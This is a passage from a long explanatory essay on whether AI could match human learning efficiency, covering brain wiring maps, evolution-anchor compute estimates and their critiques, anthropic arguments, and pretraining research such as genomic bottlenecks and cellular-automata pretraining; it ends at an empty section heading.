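Biologists could also study the finished brain instead of the genome. Since 1986 they have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but they have not been able to work out from the map alone how the worm learns. A list of connections doesn't include how strong they are or what makes them change.

Even a map that included connection strengths could be consistent with several learning rules. Suppose a rat hears a bell, and food follows six times out of ten. Its brain might count how often food follows each cue, or it might adjust a connection only when all the cues together predicted the food wrongly. Either way, the bell's connection settles at a strength of about 0.6, so the map would look the same.

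Now a light starts to come on with every bell. The light's connection also rises to 0.6 in the brain that counts, but it stays near zero in the brain that learns from surprises, because the bell already predicts the food as well as possible. To tell the two rules apart, researchers need to know both what the rat experienced and how its brain is wired.

An adult brain's wiring also reflects what it has learned during its lifetime. A commenter on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* compares DNA to the source code for training a neural network. That code can be tiny even when the trained weights fill terabytes. Trying to identify what a brain inherited by studying an adult's wiring is like trying to work out the training code from those weights.

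Patel put a similar objection to Marblestone. Researchers can inspect every weight in a language model and still can't explain why it is intelligent. They know its learning algorithm because they wrote it, so Patel asked why a map of the brain would reveal the brain's algorithm.

Marblestone replied that he wants to know the brain's architecture, its learning rule, its starting state and what it is trained to do, which engineers can describe for their own networks. He doesn't need to know how the brain represents the Golden Gate Bridge. A wiring map would rule out some proposed learning rules. Some of these rules need pathways that carry detailed error signals back from elsewhere in the brain, and a good map could show whether those pathways exist. The brain wouldn't need them if each synapse changed using only signals from the two neurons it joins.

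He says neuroscientists don't know even basic things, such as whether the front of the cortex connects to hearing areas the same way it connects to visual areas. Designing a separate experiment for each question takes far too long, but a map could answer many at once.

Newer maps should also contain more information. The standard method images very thin slices of brain with an electron microscope, which shows the outlines of cells but few of their molecules. E11 Bio, a research organisation that Marblestone's organisation supports, instead uses light microscopes, which can show the type of each cell and the molecules at each synapse. That still doesn't give the exact strength of a connection, so researchers would also record the activity of some neurons and train a model to predict activity from structure.

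The main obstacle is cost. Marblestone cites a Wellcome Trust estimate of several billion dollars for the first complete map of a mouse brain. E11 and others are trying to reduce that to the low tens of millions. A human brain is about a thousand times larger, so if mapping a mouse brain cost $20 million, mapping a human brain would cost about $20 billion.

Marblestone would start by mapping a whole mouse brain, the human steering subsystem, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. He thinks this could make real progress for a few hundred million to a few billion dollars. Comparing species should help show which wiring is inherited and which comes from experience, since wiring that is the same in every mouse but different in shrews is probably inherited. He thinks the work could take ten years even with a very large effort, and accepts that the results would hardly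 matter if AI transforms the world much sooner.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives reasons to doubt that brain wiring maps would help engineers. As of 2024, complete maps had contributed nothing to the leading neural networks. Researchers have proposed learning rules based on biology since 1949, and none has beaten backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. This record is a good reason not to expect quick results, but it is weaker evidence about maps of mammal brains, because nobody had a complete one to work from.

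We may be able to copy some of what the brain does without understanding it. A network that learns to recognise cats in pictures could also learn to predict a person's brain activity when they see the same pictures. Marblestone suggests that this might lead the network to represent cats as people do, and so to generalise better. But brain recordings are far scarcer than labelled pictures, and a network trained this way would copy a mixture of what people inherit and what they learn.

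### Size, evidence and search

One of Dynomight's readers suggested that the algorithm behind human intelligence probably takes few bits to store and that the hard part is finding it, and Dynomight largely agreed. A 128-bit encryption key is also small but hard to find. It fits into 16 bytes, and a short message is enough to check a guess, but there are 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible keys, far too many to try them all.

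We can do a similar calculation for brain designs. Suppose a design takes *K* bits to write down, so there are 2<sup>*K*</sup> possible designs. An engineer who wants one that fails in at most a fraction ε of cases tests every design on *m* randomly chosen cases and keeps any that passes them all.

A design that fails more often than ε has less than a (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup> chance of passing every test by luck, and this is at most e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. There are at most 2<sup>*K*</sup> such designs, so the chance that any of them slips through is at most 2<sup>*K*</sup> × e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. To keep that chance below δ, the number of test cases should be at least:

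*m* = (*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The table shows the results for an engineer who accepts one failure in ten (ε = 0.1) and a 1 per cent risk of choosing a worse design by mistake (δ = 0.01). The last row uses Yudkowsky's guess of 7.5 megabytes for wiring the brain.

| Size of the design | Possible designs | Test cases needed | Time to try every design, at 10<sup>18</sup> a second |
|---|---|---|---|
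| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 115 | almost none |
| 20 bits | about a million | 185 | almost none |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 740 | 40,000 years |
| 60 million bits (7.5 MB) | a number with 18 million digits | 420 million | a number of years with 18 million digits |

Each extra bit in a design's description requires only about seven more test cases but doubles the number of designs to try. A large design can therefore need a manageable number of test cases and still be impossible to find by brute force.

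The formula assumes that at least one design passes every test, and that the tests are drawn independently from the same range of situations in which the engineer will use the design. The number of tests it gives is always enough, but fewer might be enough too.

Testing a way of learning can take an entire lifetime per trial, because the engineer has to let the learner grow up in some environment and then see whether it has become competent. If each of 420 million learners heard its own 200 million words, the total would be 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> words, about 2,500 times V4-Pro's training text. Evolution had enough lives for this, since even 10,000 ancestors per generation, over the 260,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, add up to 2.6 billion. An engineer might be able to use much shorter lifetimes if doing well in a short one predicts doing well in a long one.

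Evolution didn't have to try every design, because even a slightly better brain helps the animal that has it. A lock with 60 million two-way switches could take 2<sup>60 million</sup> attempts to open if it gave no sign until every switch was right, but 60 million would be enough if each switch clicked in the right position. Evolving a brain falls somewhere between these cases, since many changes help only in combination with others.

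The search is also easier if many designs work. If one design in a thousand were good enough, trying a few thousand at random would probably find one, however many bits each takes to write down. Birds are some evidence that there is more than one good design. Marblestone says they may have separately evolved something like a cortex, without the six layers of the mammalian one, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* describes ravens and parrots as almost as clever as chimpanzees. But birds and mammals share an ancestor whose brain could already learn, so they don't show how common good designs are among random ones.

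The amount of data evolution used may also be weak evidence of how much a better search would need. Pope points out that what animals learn in their lifetimes is lost when they die, except for what they pass on through culture. Engineers don't have to lose so much, because they can save what a network learned and measure exactly what it got wrong.

Selection is less wasteful when measured in deaths. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes J. B. S. Haldane's result that the number of deaths needed to spread a variant through a population doesn't depend on how strong selection is. Kimura showed that this number exactly matches the information gained. If one individual in 1,024 has the variant at first, spreading it to everyone gains ten bits, whether the spread takes a few generations or thousands. Selection is wasteful mostly because it uses nothing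 else that happened in those lives.

A wasteful search can produce an efficient learner. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern compares evolution to bankruptcy, a slow and costly way to find out that a firm plans badly. The surviving firms may still plan quickly and well. So Pope's objection gives engineers reason to hope for a less wasteful search than evolution's, but they still have to find one that works.

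Dynomight suggests that evolution may not have been "optimizing for intelligence all that hard". Much of the genome keeps cells alive, and Marblestone notes how many genes we share with yeast. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) supports this by arguing that information about one part of the body can't grow faster than selection on that part allows. If intelligence rarely affected survival, the brain's design might contain few bits of useful information and be easier to find.

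However, selection could have favoured good learning without favouring algebra. An animal that eats a poisonous berry wouldn't survive a thousand more, so learning from few mistakes has been useful for as long as animals have learned. Even at a tenth of the slow limit, selection could have added 7.5 megabytes of information over the history of animals, if later changes didn't erase it.

### Could the method be simple?

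The strongest objection to Dynomight is that the human method may be short enough for someone to work out. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimates that the genome holds only 23 million bytes of information, less than Microsoft Word, and he thinks the brain's starting design is fairly simple. Sutskever's argument from mathematics and programming also points to a general method.

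Even a general method could require a long description if it consists of many older abilities working together, because the description would have to include how they fit together.

A short method can also be hard to find. Dynomight opens an essay by asking which single idea someone with a time machine should send back to 2005 to speed up AI. Many people would choose the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its basic idea fits on a page, yet researchers didn't publish it until 2017. Dynomight would send back the even shorter advice to use as much data as possible.

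Researchers can find short ideas without searching blindly, because they can reason about why a method should work and test it on a small network in an afternoon. An automatic search would then only have to choose the settings, as *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* predicts. Thirty settings with ten possible values each take about 100 bits to specify. That is still too many combinations to try them all, but engineers can improve a few settings at a time, which is much easier than searching for 60 million bits.

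Researchers have already found at least one piece of the brain's method in this way, without a wiring map or a rerun of evolution. Temporal-difference learning trains a value function by correcting each prediction of reward using the next one. Richard Sutton developed the method for computers, and neuroscientists found that dopamine seems to carry the same kind of correction signal.

Dynomight is therefore right that the human example doesn't guarantee a quick way around the shortage of text, but the argument doesn't show that one would be hard to find. The difficulty depends on how many designs would work and how much guidance researchers have in looking for them, and nobody knows either. Researchers haven't yet found a method as efficient as a child's, but this is only moderate evidence that such a method is complicated, because for most of the past decade companies could improve their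 models by adding more text and had less reason to look for ways to use less.

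## What would it take to run evolution again in a computer?

Even if nobody can read what evolution learned, engineers could in principle make a computer learn it again. They would simulate animals with nervous systems, let the more successful ones have more offspring, and continue until something as intelligent as a person appeared, without having to understand how its brain worked. This would take an enormous amount of computing, but estimates of how much differ by more than 30 powers of ten.

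### Counting the work of nervous systems

The best-known estimate is the evolution anchor, from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to forecast when anyone could afford to train an AI system that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The evolution anchor is one of her six estimates of the computation this would take. It assumes that engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection, so training would take as much computation as all animal nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers.

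Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Animals separated from other living things about 600 million years ago, and nearly all of them have neurons, so Cotra counts from then, which she rounds to 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Most animals are tiny. Nematodes, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*, probably number between 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> at any moment, and she takes 10<sup>21</sup> as the average number of animals alive. She assumes that each does as much computation as a nematode, about 10,000 FLOP per second. That is plausible for *C. elegans*, whose 7,000 or so synapses would do about this much if each handled one or two signals a second. Multiplying the three factors gives the total:

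10<sup>16</sup> seconds × 10<sup>21</sup> animals × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

Large brains hardly affect the result. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second each, seven billion people do slightly less computation than all nematodes combined, and there were no people for nearly all of the period.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead of animals. They assumed 10<sup>19</sup> insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons. The crudest models of a neuron need about one FLOP per second, while the most detailed ones need about 10<sup>10</sup>. Over a billion years, that comes to between 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP, although the paper gives a minimum a thousand times lower. Cotra's total is therefore close to the computation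 needed with the crudest neuron models.

Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its training took at most 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The true figure is lower because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The evolution anchor is at least 300 trillion times as much. Even if the largest training runs of 2026 used a thousand times V4-Pro's maximum, they would fall short by a factor of 300 billion.

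Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, point out that the world's nematodes do that much computation in about two seconds. Anyone who used the evolution anchor to predict what a given amount of computing can achieve would have expected very little of GPT-4. Cotra gave the anchor only 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast. It has been more influential as an upper limit, on the reasoning that engineers with as much computing as evolution used could, at worst, do what evolution did.

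We can also use her factors to count evolution's data. They give 10<sup>37</sup> seconds of animal life, while an 18-year-old has been awake for 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds. However, selection used very little of the animals' experience.

### The world around the animals

Sempere objects that Cotra counts only the computation needed to simulate neurons. A program that plays Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. Similarly, a simulated worm can't respond to a smell unless the computer works out which smells reach it.

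Sempere gives Minecraft as an example of a world that takes little compute to simulate, since it runs on a home computer capable of about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per second. His example of a world that takes a lot is a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running Minecraft's hardware for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds would take 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, while running a supercomputer that has simulated the global atmosphere for the same time would take 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>. They treat the second figure as a minimum because it covers only the air. Adding it to Cotra's total would raise that total by only four parts in a trillion.

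But neither of these worlds could hold the animals. A computer running Minecraft simulates only one player's surroundings, and a weather simulation divides the air into blocks that are usually kilometres wide. Simulating surroundings as detailed as a Minecraft player's for each of 10<sup>21</sup> worms would take 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP, or 50 million times the computation needed for their nervous systems.

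As a compromise, one of Sempere's readers suggested dividing the Earth's surface into squares ten metres across and giving each one a computer that does 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second. That makes 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> squares and a total of 5 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, half the computation needed for the nervous systems. Each worm's surroundings would get only about 5,000 FLOP per second. The computers would also have to keep neighbouring squares consistent as wind, water and animals crossed between them.

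Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report in 2022, adds that each brain has to be connected to the world. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise her argument, this means simulating enough of a body for the animal to sense its surroundings and act on them. Lin doesn't think this would be technically difficult, but she expects the world and the bodies could take up a significant fraction of the total computation. She doesn't estimate how much. According to *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, some features of animals' bodies, senses and brains may have been linked as they evolved, which would be another reason to include bodies.

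The highest figure comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by the blogger Meandering Moose. The blogger argues that neurons have no special place in evolution, because a stronger heart also helps an animal survive, and that a true upper limit should include every molecule. A person contains about 10<sup>28</sup> atoms. Assuming one FLOP per second for each atom, multiplying by 10<sup>10</sup> people, by a million to allow for other life and the environment, and by 10<sup>16</sup> seconds gives 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP. (The post gives 10<sup>70</sup>, but its factors multiply to 10<sup>60</sup>.) Even this is far too low, because molecular simulations recalculate every atom's position about 10<sup>15</sup> times for each simulated second.

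| What the computer simulates | FLOP per simulated second | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| The atmosphere, in coarse blocks | 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| A computer for every 100 square metres of the Earth | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
| All nervous systems, without a world (Cotra) | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>41</sup> |
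| Minecraft-quality surroundings for every worm | 5 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> |
| Every atom, once a second | 10<sup>44</sup> | 10<sup>60</sup> |

These totals cover nearly the same length of time, but they differ by over 30 powers of ten because each assumes a different level of detail. Minecraft represents a pond as a few blocks labelled "water". A more detailed simulation would include currents and the chemicals drifting away from food, so that worms could evolve to follow a scent. A molecular simulation would track 10<sup>26</sup> atoms in every litre, and almost none of that detail would affect which worm found the food. The computation needed therefore depends on which details matter for the evolution of intelligence, and nobody knows which ones do.

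### Could a simple world be enough?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied to Sempere that rerunning evolution could mean having an AI play fairly simple games for an enormously long time, rather than simulating a detailed physical world. Cotra similarly writes in her report that programs that play video games use roughly as much computing as the games themselves, and that when several intelligent agents have to interact, they can all be copies of one model. Shulman and Bostrom expect an artificial world to work better than a natural one, because engineers could design it to reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight.

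They may be right, but a simpler world weakens the case for treating the anchor as an upper limit. That case relies on evolution having produced general intelligence on Earth, and researchers who have evolved agents in small simulated worlds have not produced it.

Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this problem when trying to work out the least detailed world that would be enough. They considered simulating only what human senses can detect, but that would leave out microbes, which greatly influenced human evolution. A smaller planet would take less computation, but it would have fewer habitats and fewer animals in which useful mutations could appear. They also considered skipping the long periods when little changed, but couldn't be sure which periods mattered. They gave up after about 15 hours, partly because they were now guessing what evolution might have needed instead of measuring what it had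 used.

### How much computation could sunlight pay for?

Energy provides a limit that doesn't require choosing a fidelity. Ege Erdil, in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information uses at least a certain amount of energy:

*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of outer space, erasing a bit takes 3 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules. The Earth receives about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules a year from the Sun, enough for roughly 10<sup>47</sup> erasures. Ahuja and Schmidt list the corrections that Erdil then makes:

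- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, so each erasure takes 100 times as much energy.
- One FLOP probably takes between 100 and 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
- Only between a hundredth and a thousandth of the Earth's energy went into evolution.

Together these leave a range of 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP a year. Erdil uses 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP a year, which comes to 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP over a billion years, or 10,000 times Cotra's figure.

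Ahuja and Schmidt replace Landauer's minimum with the energy people actually use. They divide a person's food energy by the brain's computation to get the energy per FLOP for the whole body, and get a lower figure by counting only the brain's share of that energy. They assume that the average joule reaching the Earth produced less computation than a joule in a human being, which gives an upper limit on evolution's computation of 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP using the whole body's energy, or 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> using the brain's. Both limits are slightly below Cotra's estimate, and Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses are several hundred times lower still.

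These are not firm physical limits. If all the sunlight had powered brains as efficient as ours, those brains could have performed about 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP in a billion years. Most of the reduction must therefore come from further assumptions, such as how little of the energy reached a nervous system.

Ahuja and Schmidt also warn that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. To simulate a river, for example, a computer has to calculate where the water goes, which takes energy that the river doesn't use. Even at 3 kelvin, a billion years of sunlight would power only 10<sup>56</sup> erasures, far too few for the 10<sup>60</sup> operations in the molecular simulation. So the energy limits apply to the computation that nature did, and simulating nature in detail could take much more energy.

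### Selecting for intelligence directly

Engineers could probably skip much of what evolution had to do. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, natural selection also had to produce digestion, immune systems and the chemistry that powers cells, while a computer runs on electricity. Natural selection often didn't favor intelligence, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to mature. Where most animals died young, they had little time to benefit from learning. Engineers could reward intelligence directly, stop producing mutations that always kill, and set tests that gradually become harder. Each test could also be much shorter than an animal's lifetime.

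Cotra adds that natural populations were far larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival was a noisy measure of ability. Shulman and Bostrom say the total reduction in compute could be 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. If 25 is right, rerunning evolution would take 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which an ordinary laptop could do in a day. Because the range is so wide, we still know very little about how much compute it would take.

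Simulating only our own ancestors would take much less computation. Suppose 10,000 of them were alive at a time, matching the human effective population size. Even if they all had human-sized brains, simulating their nervous systems for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds would take 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's total. But nobody could have known 600 million years ago which worms would have human descendants. The other lineages were part of the search, and they included our ancestors' predators, prey and rivals.

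Engineers could instead simulate only the last part of evolution. According to *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a million generations of a billion mammals would take between 10<sup>39</sup> and 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP, while a thousand generations of 10,000 humans would take only 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP. However, the shorter run has to start with an almost human brain, which engineers don't know how to build.

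Engineers would also have to decide what kinds of brain the simulation could produce. In *A review of the bio anchors report*, Lin argues that nobody knows how to define a set of designs that contains a general intelligence and is practical to search. If every simulated brain had a fixed set of connections, for example, selection could never produce one that grows new connections as it learns. Allowing any program would avoid that mistake, but nearly all the programs would be useless. Evolution searched among the bodies that DNA and chemistry could build, and engineers would have to find a substitute for that set. If they chose badly, even 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP might produce nothing intelligent.

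### Was the Earth lucky?

Evolution may also have needed luck to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Intelligent beings on that planet would see that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it happened on every planet with life. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the result. So the fact that we evolved doesn't show that rerunning Earth's history would usually produce intelligence. Engineers might have to simulate a vast number of planets before intelligence evolved on one.

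Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people exist, each in a numbered room. Heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand. Someone who learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms has to guess how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from everyone who exists. If the coin landed heads, she was certain to be in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was only 1 in 100. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence that many people exist. This favours tails by a factor of 100, which cancels the first effect and makes heads and tails equally likely.

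The self-indication assumption strongly suggests that intelligence evolves easily, because then there would be many more observers like us. It does so even against very strong evidence to the contrary. It also implies that the universe is certain to contain infinitely many people like us if there is any chance that it does. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will find this objectionable. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, we can't infer how hard it is for intelligence to evolve from the fact that we did, so we need other evidence.

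Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar abilities, provides some evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. One called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to the great apes in some respects. Our own ancestors are weaker evidence, because we couldn't exist to ask the question unless they had become clever, however unlikely that was. This selection effect doesn't explain the other clever animals, since we could have existed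 without them. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal was therefore probably not extremely hard.

This answers only part of the objection. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step up from a chimpanzee or a crow may be very hard, or the worm-like ancestor may have had, by luck, a kind of brain unusually easy to extend.

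Shulman and Bostrom were especially cautious about the ancestor's nervous system because they believed nervous systems had evolved only once. That is now less certain. In January 2024, Scientific American described strong new evidence that comb jellies branched off from all other animals before sponges did. Comb jellies have neurons and sponges don't, so either neurons evolved twice or the sponges' ancestors lost them. If neurons evolved twice, evolving them probably took less luck.

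The timing of evolution also provides evidence about the later steps. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to people trying to pick several locks within an hour, when we hear only about those who succeed. Some locks might normally take days, but the people we hear about must have opened them quickly. As a result, all the hard locks seem to have taken about the same time, and a similar amount of time is usually left at the end. The Earth could stay habitable for up to another billion years, so a very unlikely step in evolution should typically have taken hundreds of millions of years. The change from apes to humans took only a few million years. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it included at most one such step, and Erdil thinks it was too fast to include any.

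Erdil also uses this model to estimate how much more computation a rerun might need if evolution on Earth was lucky. If evolution needs *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them in time *T* is proportional to *T*<sup>*n*</sup>, as long as that chance is small. With ten steps, doubling the time makes success about a thousand times as likely. Based on Hanson's work, Erdil takes the chance that a planet produces a technological civilisation in ten billion years as 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. To make success reasonably likely on one planet, evolution would need about 10<sup>20/*n*</sup> times as long.

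With ten hard steps, that is 100 times as long, which would raise Cotra's total to 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP. With only two, it is 10<sup>10</sup> times as long, for a total of 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP. But the calculation covers every step from lifeless chemistry to civilisation, and engineers could skip some of them. They don't have to wait for the first cell to form, and they can program artificial neurons from the start. If the hard steps came before neurons evolved, luck would add little to the computation needed, unless real neurons have some important property that artificial ones lack.

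## Can engineers give a network a useful starting point without evolution?

Engineers already have a partial substitute for evolution in text written by people, whose brains evolved. Pretraining on this text turns a network with random weights into one that can learn from examples in a prompt and be trained further in particular skills. Researchers have also tried to create a good starting point with less text by compressing a trained network, training on artificial patterns, writing the prior by hand or evolving simulated creatures.

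### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

In Patel's October 2025 interview *AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution". He doesn't know how to rerun evolution, but training a network to imitate documents from the internet also gives it a lot of built-in knowledge and some intelligence that engineers can build on.

One of his failures shows why the starting point matters. In OpenAI's early years, he worked on a program that was supposed to learn to operate web pages by trial and error. It began by typing and clicking more or less at random, so it hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. Developers now train programs for the same kind of work by starting from a language model, which has already been trained on text about forms, passwords and shopping baskets.

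Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that during pretraining the model memorises facts but also develops circuits for noticing and continuing patterns, including patterns that were not in its training text. In-context learning, in which the model learns from its prompt, depends on those circuits. On this view, pretraining is an outer loop and in-context learning is the inner loop.

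Sutskever told Patel that pretraining is meant to stand in for both evolution and the first 15 or so years of life, though he sees big differences from each. A 15-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands what they do know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

If pretraining does the work of both evolution and childhood learning, comparing V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens with a person's 200 million words is unfair, because some of the tokens taught the model things a newborn inherits. Nobody knows how many, because the same sentence can teach a model a fact about France and slightly improve its general ability to use context.

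Training on text can teach a model much of what evolved and educated minds do. To predict the next line of a legal argument, a model has to learn some of what a lawyer checks and in what order. Sutskever describes the training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text".

The projection leaves out more than the physical details that people seldom put into words. Writers also tend to record what they learned but not how they learned it, and a textbook proof rarely includes the false starts. Some text does show people learning, such as a forum thread in which a beginner makes a mistake, reads a correction and tries again. But no text records how the beginner's synapses changed. A model can learn to write like people who learn quickly without acquiring the learning rule their brains use.

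Sutskever is also unsure whether pretraining can reproduce the value function he thinks emotions give people. A model might learn to describe regret from novels, but that may not help it abandon a bad plan early. He suspects human emotions are simple enough for researchers to map, and if he is right, engineers might be able to program a substitute directly.

Karpathy thinks models may know too much. They rely on what they remember, which doesn't help with problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", the part that solves problems. Evolution had to leave most such knowledge out because the genome is too small to hold it.

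### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador's group suspects that the genome's small size is an advantage, because only the most widely useful wiring fits through it. In the experiments described earlier, Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small network, the artificial genome, to generate the weights of a much larger one. They were looking for a low value of

*J* = *E*<sub>0</sub> + γ*H*

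where *E*<sub>0</sub> is the large network's error before it has had any training of its own, *H* is the size of the genome, and γ sets how heavily size counts. In practice they chose a size and then reduced the error as far as they could.

The method worked even better on video games than on handwritten digits. In BeamRider, where the player shoots down enemy ships, a network with 3.3 million parameters played almost as well on its first attempt as a trained one. The genome that generated it contained fewer than a thousand numbers, making it about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

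The best evidence that compressing a network improves it comes from a simulated cheetah rewarded for moving forward quickly. Networks that started from random weights often learned to tumble along on their heads or slide on their backs, while networks generated from a genome a fifth of their size ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers made gravity 50 per cent stronger, the generated networks did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts. Exact copies of ordinary trained networks took much longer because they first had to unlearn their old habits. So compression did remove habits that worked only in one setting. But this was fivefold compression of a skill the network had already practised, which falls far short of showing that a genome-sized bottleneck produces a general learner.

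Making the genome also took more training than it saved any single network. For the digits, the 500 cycles took 5 million image viewings, whereas an ordinary network trains fully from random weights in about 1.2 million. The extra training can be worthwhile if many networks start from the same genome, as many animals do, but the genome still contains only what was already learned in training.

The human genome would have to compress the wiring of the cortex about 400,000-fold, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*. That is over 100 times the compression in BeamRider. Bigger networks may compress further, because the genome identifies each neuron by a binary label. Doubling the number of neurons adds one digit to each label but quadruples the number of possible connections. Size helps compression only if the wiring follows rules that a small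 network can express.

In a more recent study, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained the generator directly on task errors, so it didn't need a separately trained network to copy. In one of their two memory tasks, a network sees ones and zeros one at a time and has to report whether the last two add up to an odd number, and likewise for the last three, four and so on, up to 40. The network is a chain of modules with identical internal wiring, one for each length, and the generator supplies the connections from each module to the next. With 80 neurons in a module, those connections have about 240,000 weights. The generator has only a few thousand adjustable numbers, and it barely grows when the chain gets longer. When modules were small, networks wired by the generator also withstood random damage to their connections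 better than directly trained ones.

But Hamidi and colleagues measure efficiency as the difficulty of the task divided by the number of parameters. A network with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily need fewer examples, so we can't tell from their results whether the network learned from less data.

### Training on patterns before language

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each step according to a rule about their neighbours. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used 12 by 12 grids with ten possible states per cell, and generated each rule by giving a tiny neural network random weights. They turned successive grids into tokens and trained a language model to predict what came next. Every sequence had its own rule, so memorising old sequences helped little, and the model had to work out the new rule from the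 grids it had just seen.

After 164 million tokens of this, they trained the model on web text, mathematics or computer code in the usual way. They measured progress by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Models that had started with automata finished with 4 to 6 per cent lower perplexity than models that had not, and reached the other models' final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. In the largest experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters needed about 61 billion tokens to reach the same perplexity as an ordinary model trained on 98 billion. So 164 million tokens that a computer can easily generate replaced about 37 billion tokens of text, more than 200 times as many.

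Extra training alone doesn't explain this, because starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text helped less. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, which use information from earlier tokens, and resetting those layers to random weights did the most damage. Some attention units find earlier occurrences of a pattern, and after training on the automata, the models had 22 times as many of these as randomly initialised models. Other researchers have linked such units to in-context learning.

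Training a network on patterns on a grid can prepare it to learn language. This makes it more plausible that children learn language using abilities that predate language, but it doesn't show that they do.

The effects on problem-solving were mixed. On school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, the share solved rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts at each, it rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent. The improvement on the main coding test was too small to distinguish from chance. With automata that had ten or more states per cell, the benefit peaked at a moderate amount of automata training. The patterns that helped most with code were simpler than those that helped most with web text. Lee and colleagues found larger gains at 3 billion parameters than at 1.6 billion, which is encouraging, but V4-Pro trained on over 300 times as much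 text as their largest model.

### Writing the prior by hand

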